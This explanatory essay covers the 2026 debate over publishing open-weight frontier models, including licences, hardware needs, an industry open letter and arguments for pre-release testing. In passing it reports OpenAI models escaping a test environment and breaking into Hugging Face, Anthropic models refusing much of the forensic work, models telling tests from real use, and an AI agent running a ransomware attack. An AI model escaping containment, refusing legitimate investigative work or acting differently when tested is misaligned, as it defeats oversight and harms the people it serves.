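# Open-weight frontier models and coalitions of labs: the case for and against publishing powerful models freely

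## What an open-weight model is and how open models came near the frontier

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people instead use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which run on computers their developers control and answer requests over the internet. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, have nearly always been closed. By the end of 2026, though, the best open-weight models trailed them by a few months. Chinese companies had built many of the strongest open-weight models, and companies and governments were arguing over whether anyone should publish models that capable.

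### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a string of word fragments, called tokens, and works out which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in the calculation. Training adjusts them automatically, using enormous quantities of text, until the model predicts well. A finished model consists of files containing these numbers, plus a small amount of code to run it, so anyone with a copy of the files has the model.

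The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has not yet learned to converse. In November 2026, the Chinese search company Baidu published a 280-billion-parameter base model called ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. The Vietnamese news site CafeF explained in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* that such a model does not work as a chatbot straight away and suits developers who want to adapt it themselves. To turn a base model into a product, the developer trains it further on smaller sets of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

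Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An open release spares everyone else that expense. A hospital can then fine-tune the model for medical notes, or a university can fine-tune it for a minority language. Someone else can use the same method to remove the model's refusals.

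A model's refusals are a safeguard built into its weights, so they come with the download. Other safeguards operate outside the model and don't come with it, such as filters that scan requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a user wants a model to find a flaw in server software and write code to exploit it. The user might be testing an employer's system or planning to break into a stranger's.

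A request to a closed service comes from an account, so the company has the customer's name or at least a payment method, and it can turn away customers it does not trust. Before the model sees the text, a filter may inspect it and block it or send it elsewhere. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical summary of its largest model, records how often such controls were triggered when the Beijing company ran rival systems on 80 in-house programming tasks, some of which concern security. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and switched to a fallback model on 13, and the cyber filter of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped ten. If a request passes the filter, the model may still refuse it because it was trained to. If the model answers, a second filter can check the answer, and the service can attach a watermark that marks the text or image as machine-made. The company keeps logs, so staff can notice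 that one account has sent forty such requests in a night, and ban it. When they discover a weakness in the model, they can repair it for every user at once or withdraw the model.

When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, their requests never leave their machine. There is no account to check, and no filter unless the user installs one. The model keeps its trained refusals only until the user removes them. The developer has no log of how the model is used, so it cannot observe abuse or trace an incident to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It can publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most open models are hosted, can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual misusers. But deleting the page doesn't remove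 copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

Many users of open models rent access from a company that runs the weights on its own servers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 through a single marketplace on the day its weights came out. These hosts can check accounts, filter content and keep logs, as a closed service can. Each host decides whether to do so, and users who dislike its decision can switch to another host.

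Users of an open-weight model gain control that its developer gives up. They can keep patient records or source code on their own premises, and the model keeps working if its maker goes bankrupt or cuts off a country. Outside researchers can also examine the model's internals, which a closed service does not expose.

### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, they can use a hosted model through one application only. At the third, they can use it through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model while it stays on the developer's servers, as OpenAI allows with GPT-5. The fifth level is the open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1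 or Meta's Llama 4. At the sixth and seventh, developers also publish the training data and code, with limits on use at the sixth (BLOOM, from the BigScience research project) and none at the seventh.

Newspapers and companies tend to call everything from the fifth level upwards "open source". *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) says outright that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, disagrees with this usage. Its Open Source AI Definition of 2024 requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make study and modification possible, developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data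 for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They need not release the data itself, since they may have no right to pass on medical records or copyrighted books.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I adds the datasets and a research paper, all under open licences. Tse and colleagues say that both this framework and the Open Source Initiative's scheme treat openness as a spectrum. That description fits the framework better, because under the Open Source Initiative's scheme a model either qualifies or does not.

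Few prominent models would qualify as open source under the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe. The ten criteria printed beside that result come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data requirement, so the finding makes sense only against the AI definition. Some models are published in full. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, and Nvidia, the American chip company, lists the weights, data, recipe and evaluation tools for its Nemotron 3 models as public.

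Licence terms vary independently of these levels, and they can be strict. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, as Willison quotes it, requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before commercial use if its revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. Internal use is exempt from the conditions, according to TechInformed, a business technology site. Other licences forbid particular uses, such as weapons work or fraud. But a licence has only legal force, so the files run just as well for someone who has broken its terms, and the developer usually can't find out. Terms like Moonshot's therefore bind large companies, which operate in public and have something to lose in court, but do very little to stop an anonymous criminal.

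### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

The argument over publishing weights began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but OpenAI declined to publish it in full because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first, then two larger ones, and finally the complete weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was the first well-known staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and publishes the full weights last. OpenAI kept the weights of its later language models private until 2025.

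Meta took the opposite course, at first partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered its LLaMA models, of up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the files on a public forum, and Meta could not recall them. That July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A year later it released Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Bengio and colleagues do not count the Llama models as open source because of the restrictions in their licences.

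China took the lead among open models in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published DeepSeek-R1. The model was trained to reason at length before answering, and it matched OpenAI's o1, then only a few months old, on a number of benchmarks. Its low cost startled investors. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), commentators at the time attributed the low cost to the model's architecture, heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and thrift forced by American export controls on chips. That August, OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before publishing them, it fine-tuned copies for harmful purposes to test how dangerous an adversary could make them, and reported that the copies stayed below its threshold for high capability.

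### The leading open models of 2026

Releases came quickly in 2026, and the models grew. Nearly all the large ones use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks ("experts") and the model uses only a few blocks for each token. Such models therefore have two sizes, total parameters and active parameters. At the beginning of December the main ones were these:

- **Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro** (Moonshot AI, China). Both have 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, each under its own licence. The K3.1 Pro licence, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, keeps the separate agreement for large hosts and makes products with over 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, display the model's name. TechNode's *Moonshot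 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei has made the model run on its own chips.
- **GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3** (Z.ai, China). British and American government testers called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages.
- **DeepSeek V4** (DeepSeek, China), with a later V4.1 Flash. In August DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, by Mozilla's account.
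- **MiMo** (Xiaomi, China), from the phone maker.
- **Mistral Large 4** (Mistral AI, France). Its weights came out in the same week as K3.1 Pro's, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.
- **Ergo** (Amazon, United States), published on 1 December, with 1.1 trillion parameters and 55 billion active. The licence is free and allows commercial products, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Anews, in *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).
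- **Muse Glimmer** (Meta, United States), released in August. Amazon (2026), in its launch comparison for Ergo, also includes a Meta model called Muse Spark Open.
- **Nemotron 3** (Nvidia, United States), a family that runs from Nano to Ultra, under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. Nvidia also leads the Nemotron Coalition, a group of labs that build open models together.

Other models are close behind or forthcoming. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and compares it with four open-weight rivals of 428 to 975 billion, including GLM-5.2. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Alibaba promised in July to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Tencent made a similar promise in November for Hy4, which has 770 billion parameters.

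On 3 December, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models and Ergo first among American open models. He placed K3.1 Pro at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

### What it takes to run one

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but not everyone can run it because of the memory it requires. To work at a usable speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory close to the processors. The space they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

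Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. At that precision, 2.8 trillion parameters need

2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with less precise weights of 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which brings the figure down to 1.4 terabytes. The published files come to 1.56 terabytes, by Willison's count. Most of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, MXFP4, which stores an extra 8-bit scaling number for every 32 weights. Each weight therefore takes up 4.25 bits, and the total rises to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest could be explained if Moonshot kept slightly under 2 percent of the weights at 16 bits.

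The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce this requirement. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and picks 16 of them for every token, in addition to two that it always uses. Each step uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total, which makes the model quick and cheap to run for its size. But the next token may need any of the other experts, so all of them have to be available.

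A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 2 percent of Kimi K3's weights. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill twenty of them. The copy of Moonshot's model card on Dell's site lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Eight of those chips have a little over 2 terabytes of memory between them, enough for the weights and about half a terabyte of working space for the conversations in progress. Enthusiasts can use less hardware if they accept slow answers. When Moonshot published the earlier Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, Willison (2025) relayed a developer's report that a 4-bit version ran on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. Kimi K3 would need four by the same arithmetic.

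Altering the model can take far more memory than running it. Conventional fine-tuning of every weight uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program must store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, or the memory of roughly twenty of those eight-chip servers. Other methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which needs little more memory than running the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for now if the actors must own the hardware, but people can also rent servers by the hour.

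### Three positions on publication

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 200 other organisations support publishing models freely. They argue that the world needs open models at the frontier and that premature restrictions stifle progress. Others want developers to test each model before release, including what it can do after an adversary has altered it, and to withhold the weights of any that prove dangerous, because nobody can take a release back. A third camp objects specifically to Chinese models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2026 that the United States restrict new deployments of them in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place.

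## The case for publishing powerful models freely

In July 2026, as Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. They argued that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through the whole economy, not by having the single best model, and that open weights are an important part of doing so. Researchers and campaigners have since made a broader case that focuses more on science and political power than on American leadership.

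### Who signed the letter

Most of the 25 signatories were businesses. Nvidia and Dell make hardware. Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Box, Telnyx, Replit and Perplexity sell software and services. Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs and Reflection develop models, Hugging Face hosts them and Arena ranks them. The investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator also signed, as did Mariana Minerals, a mining company. The others were Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group for start-ups. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X.

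OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign on the first day. Constantin observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that these three leaders in closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia launched on 27 July to build and share security tools. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam takes this to mean that the two companies oppose restrictions on open models as a category but have not committed their own research and code to a shared defence.

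Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with an updated list, named more than 270. The new signatories included Amazon, SpaceX and the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, but he disputed the letter's claims about security.

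Many signatories sell chips, hosting or applications, which become more valuable when models are plentiful. Axios remarked that a company's business model helps predict its view. This commercial interest is a reason to check the signatories' premises, but it doesn't make the premises false.

### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argue that open weights cut costs. Universities, public bodies and start-ups that use published weights don't have to train a model themselves or pay a frontier developer for every request. They can also use small specialised models for routine work and save the largest for hard problems. The signatories conclude that open weights will help bring AI into factories, farms and classrooms. These users do save the cost of training, but a model the size of Kimi K3 is still expensive to run. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI only as far as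 they make it cheaper than renting a closed model.

Publishing models freely is supposed to lower prices by increasing competition. When several companies host the same model, as with Kimi K3, they have to compete on price and speed, and application developers can switch between them. The signatories expect this competition to extend to chips and cloud services and to keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which customers would welcome. The argument assumes that someone will keep paying to train models and then publish them freely.

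The third argument is that open weights give customers more independence once they have come to depend on AI. A closed provider can raise its prices, change its rules or retire the model, and the customer may lose whatever it has built on top. A customer that holds the weights keeps control of its data and of any improvements it makes to the model. The AI-insurance firm Armilla points out in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* that such a customer may still rely on rented computers, restricted chips, outside security updates and the terms of a licence. But it can change supplier, which matters most when an essential system runs on the model.

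### The security argument and its concession

On security, the signatories concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition, for two reasons.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can run and adapt themselves. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Intruders can breach closed models, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. If an economy relies on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories conclude that safety "may depend on giving more people the ability to test and strengthen the models".

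Events have supported the premise about closed services. Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model while it was still in a tightly limited trial, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recounts in *6 months to live for open models* (2026). In the same month as the letter, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's models refused much of the forensic work, so Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

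But these cases show only that closed models can be dangerous too, not that publication makes a model safer. The signatories admit that the developer loses control of a published model, so they have to argue that the benefits of publication outweigh this loss.

They also do not make clear what kind of restriction they would accept. They object to "premature" restrictions and favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a failed safety test before release counts as a demonstration, their position is compatible with testing first. But if the harm must already have happened, the proof will come only after the weights have been released and can no longer be recalled. Over 270 organisations with different interests could sign partly because the wording allows both readings. The letter's defence of distillation is also vague, since it separates legitimate uses from "unlawful efforts"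 without saying how to tell them apart.

### Power, science and local use

Defenders of open weights outside the industry often value them mainly because nobody can recall a published model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, writes in *Mozilla President* (2026) that the episode unnerved governments and companies around the world because it raised the prospect of one government cutting off technology that others rely on. He wants "middle powers", such as Canada and the members of the European Union, to build on open-source AI instead. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes businesses and states hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". Downloaded weights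 meet that need because no one can withdraw them, which is also why they alarm safety researchers.

A related fear is that a few companies will decide whose values AI reflects. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that a handful of laboratories, training mostly on their own data and in their own language, will bring one culture's outlook into everyone else's daily life. Open weights are a partial remedy, since others can fine-tune a model for languages its developer neglected. Landay also expects closed services to follow other online platforms, which served their users well at first and exploited them later. Leaving such a service becomes harder over time because it holds more and more of the user's history.

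Open weights also help scientific research. To repeat an experiment, a researcher needs the original model. A company can alter or retire a closed model at any time, but a saved copy of open weights stays the same. Landay notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out of published research that others could take apart and extend. In an interview with Turing Post, Lambert called open models "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", though he doubts they will ever catch up with closed ones.

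Landay calls releasing weights alone "open distribution", because it lets people run a model but not see what it learned from or work out why it behaves as it does. He wants developers to release the code and tools as well, along with the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. Surman's case also depends on this fuller release, since he says anyone can "look under the hood" of open-source AI. But none of the notable releases in Mozilla's own survey included the data recipe, so the scientific argument supports a kind of release that hardly any prominent developer makes.

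*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) also points to the advantages of running a model locally. A self-driving car or a rescue drone has to respond without the delay of sending data to a distant computer, and has to keep working if the connection fails. This is a good argument for publishing small models, but Kimi K3 is too large to run on a drone. The argument supports publishing models of that size only indirectly, when developers use them to produce smaller ones. Privacy, which matters to hospitals among others, is a stronger reason to publish large models.

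### Why defenders expect a ban to fail

Some defenders accept that open models carry serious risks but argue that governments could not contain those risks by restricting release. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, also a Mozilla fellow, and Arvind Narayanan make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments limited, at enormous cost, because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they say, because its core techniques are well known and adversaries can match the frontier within months. They think export controls on chips do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach.

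A ban would therefore have to keep expanding. To hold a capability back for more than a few months, a government would need to license releases, restrict open weights and eventually limit access to capable closed models too. Each advance would then bring new demands for control. Kapoor and Narayanan say such measures need more justification the more they apply before any harm has occurred, burden toolmakers instead of wrongdoers and bypass the normal lawmaking process. A ban on open weights by executive order would do all three.

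Supporters of open release would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI-assisted security testing, and people who report flaws would earn rewards. These defences work regardless of whose model an attacker uses. Supporters cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed software streams of unexpected input until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download a fuzzer, but defenders gained more than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

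Language models can exploit flaws as well as find them, whereas a fuzzer leaves the exploiting to a person. Shivam reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an AI agent that had carried out a ransomware attack from beginning to end. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition may be painful. They recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading websites in the early years of the internet, and they allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They object to a permanent system of control, so their argument applies much less to a short delay.

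Lambert argues that if the United States banned a model that remained legal in China, American companies would stop using it, while criminals could still download it. He thinks only a global agreement could limit open models, and he sees no sign of one. This argument works well against a ban on using published weights, but less well against asking a developer not to publish them, because there would be nothing to download until another developer published a comparable model.

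Lambert had also addressed the danger itself in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He noted that similar alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 had faded, and that the largest models are expensive to run. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters. A model that size would need around a hundred H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. Teenagers couldn't afford that, but a successful criminal gang could, and Kimi K3 needs far less hardware.

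Lambert called it a "total blessing" that open models arrived 6 to 18 months after closed ones, since the delay gave people time to study each new capability. By Raschka's estimate, the gap for the best open model had narrowed to about three months by December, which weakens this reassurance. Lambert acknowledged that cyber abuse might be a red line beyond which publishing a model becomes "morally grey". He thought it was too early to stop open models for that reason, and he objected to letting one private company judge the security of infrastructure that the whole world depends on.

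### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories begin their letter by describing programmers in the 1980s who shared their code when most companies guarded theirs. Software written by those programmers' successors now supports most of the internet. The signatories infer from this history that openness can make AI cheaper, more widespread and more secure. But open-source software gained each of these advantages for a different reason, and some of those reasons don't apply to AI models.

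Of the benefits of open-source software, reuse carries over best to open-weight models. A company can adapt a published model and sell the result within the terms of the licence, much as it would with a library of code. Surman cites research estimating that open-source software has created $8.8 trillion in value for its users, and that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Those figures don't measure AI, but published models save money in the same way, because one party builds something expensive and many others use it.

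The benefits of inspecting source code carry over only partly to weights. A programmer can read source code, find the missing check that lets an intruder in, and show it to somebody else, but nobody can read weights this way because a single number among trillions means nothing by itself. Researchers instead have to experiment on the model by running it on thousands of requests, tracing the activity inside it, or retraining a copy to see what changes. They can do much more of this with the weights than through a closed service, which partly supports Brookings's claim that open systems are easier to evaluate. But experiments only sample a model's behaviour, so they may all miss a serious flaw.

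The comparison with open-source software does not hold for repairs. In an open-source project, a volunteer writes a correction, the maintainers add it to the shared version, and users install the update. Armilla writes that "nobody submits a patch to a weight file." Someone who fine-tunes a model creates a separate version, and the original developer has no simple way to combine thousands of these into a better one. The developer's own fixes also don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

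Old software also stays on machines that nobody updates, but the owner usually has a reason to fix it, because a security hole in a company's server exposes the company. But a criminal has a strong reason to keep an old copy of a model that will help write malware. The comparison with software therefore holds for faults that hurt the model's own user, such as wrong answers to medical questions, but not for misuse.

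Defenders of open release can accept this and still argue that the repair should happen elsewhere. An attacker needs a vulnerable target as well as a model, and the target's owner does want to fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience follows this reasoning, and in April Lambert asked whether organisations could fine-tune open models close to the level of Mythos to harden their own systems. For this to work, weak points must be found and repaired before attackers reach them, which is more plausible for software than for the human body. According to the marketing-trade site PPC Land, Amodei warned in his response to the letter that capable models might help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to mount. Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials,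 because an attacker still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill that can't be downloaded with a model.

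## The case for testing first and withholding dangerous models

People who want models tested before publication base their case on the fact that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published. Some of these people publish models themselves. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In it, Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional".

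Withholding a harmless model is therefore a much less serious mistake than publishing a dangerous one. The first deprives the public of the model for a few months, while the second exposes the public to it for as long as criminals find it useful. While nobody knows which kind of model it is, a developer that waits can still decide either to publish it or to withhold it.

### Why a mistaken release is hard to contain

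Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or withdraw the model, as Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorists' use of AI. Every step before publication therefore matters more, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Criminals' lack of skill gives only limited protection. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to a developer's own. Ordinary users can't retrain a large model, but they can download one after a professional team has removed its refusals and posted it. A developer that publishes a model makes it available to all four groups at once and can't exclude any of them.

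Tse and colleagues would therefore set the danger threshold lower for open models. A capability that is tolerable behind account checks and filters may be too dangerous to publish. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk stays acceptable even after someone has retrained the model for harm, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or restricts it to vetted users.
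- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Z.ai took the middle course with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review their thresholds periodically, because small risks that each look acceptable can add up over successive releases.

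### How much to withhold

Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks" if they want to avoid catastrophic harm, though they make no specific policy recommendations. They add that the usual tests are not enough, because bad actors can fine-tune the model to remove its protections. For models too weak to be dangerous, they accept that the benefits of publication may outweigh the added risk.

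In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, describes open-weight systems as essential to open research but warns that they can let harmful capabilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly". It recommends staged deployment and considers keeping a high-risk system's weights private a strong defence against many of the risks.

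Others would tighten the conditions as models improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and context. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that in future some weights might be available only to verified users. Those models would no longer be open-weight, and the restriction would work only if every approved user kept the weights private, which did not happen when Meta gave LLaMA to selected researchers in 2023.

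Doubts about the tests support an even stricter policy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected. A developer that takes this seriously can't treat a clean result as permission to publish, and would have to withhold every open model near the frontier until better tests exist or defences have improved. This is a coherent reason to stop open frontier releases altogether, but it doesn't establish when they should resume.

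### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Dario Amodei set out his version of the position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

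Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger exists whether or not they publish the weights. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may make these risks worse, because developers can hardly monitor or apply guardrails to a model after releasing its weights, and cannot withdraw it. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

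Besides chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, he asked for mandatory pre-release safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted the tests to show whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce that risk, perhaps with new methods such as modular training. He said that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government might agree to it.

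Amodei agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed the claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology. His case for testing requires only that nobody yet knows whether attackers will gain more.

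The statement doesn't explain what should happen when a model fails. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft and said the authorities should be able to block or reverse a release. They could block the release of an open model but couldn't reverse it once the weights were published.

The same difficulty affects the legislative proposal that accompanied the essay. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have independent evaluators review a developer's risk reports, which would appear at least every six months. A government agency could then seek fines, a halt to further releases or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. The agency could still have a closed model restricted if an evaluator found a danger in it, but the finding would come too late for a model whose weights were already public. For open models,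 outside testing therefore has to come before each release, as Amodei's July statement requires.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer has finished an open-weight model and could spend *t* months testing it before publication. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous capability, *H* the harm that capability would cause, *r* the share of the harm that testing would avert, and *B* the benefit that the public forgoes for each month of delay. Waiting pays when

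p × H × r > B × t.

Take some invented numbers. The chance of a dangerous capability is 2 percent, the harm would be $50 billion, testing would avert half of it, and each month of delay costs $100 million. With three months of testing, the two sides are

0.02 × $50 billion × 0.5 = $500 million

$100 million × 3 = $300 million.

The developer should wait. With these numbers, testing would be worthwhile for up to five months, and a three-month test would be worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 1.2 percent.

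Irreversibility raises *r*. If the model were closed, the company could withdraw it once harm appeared, so testing beforehand would avert less additional harm. If that lowered *r* from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected saving would drop to $100 million, and the company would do better to release the model and watch how people used it.

Suppose a rival is about to publish an equally capable open model without testing it. Criminals will get the dangerous capability whatever the first developer does, so its tests would prevent very little harm. If *r* falls to 0.05, the expected saving is only $50 million, and waiting is no longer worth its $300 million cost.

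The rival's model also reduces what the public loses by waiting, because people can use it in the meantime. If *B* fell below about $17 million a month, a three-month delay would be worthwhile again. But even if the public loses almost nothing, the first developer still loses customers to the rival every month, so it may publish when the public would be better off if it waited.

Requiring both developers to test would remove this pressure and restore *r* to 0.5. Amodei made this argument for compulsory rules in a further essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he warned against relying on self-regulation alone, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. A foreign developer outside the rule could do the same, so Amodei wants testing to be global. Lambert saw no sign of a global agreement.

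The formula cannot settle the dispute, because nobody knows *p* or *H* for a new model. Someone who estimated the harm at $20 billion instead of $50 billion would get an expected saving of $200 million and publish immediately.

### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wrote of Anthropic: "They won’t stop until they kneecap open source." The investor Bill Gurley said the company was reluctant to sign the letter because of its commercial strategy. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal, a claim outsiders cannot check. The commercial pressure has also grown since then. Anthropic went public in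 November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety with its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

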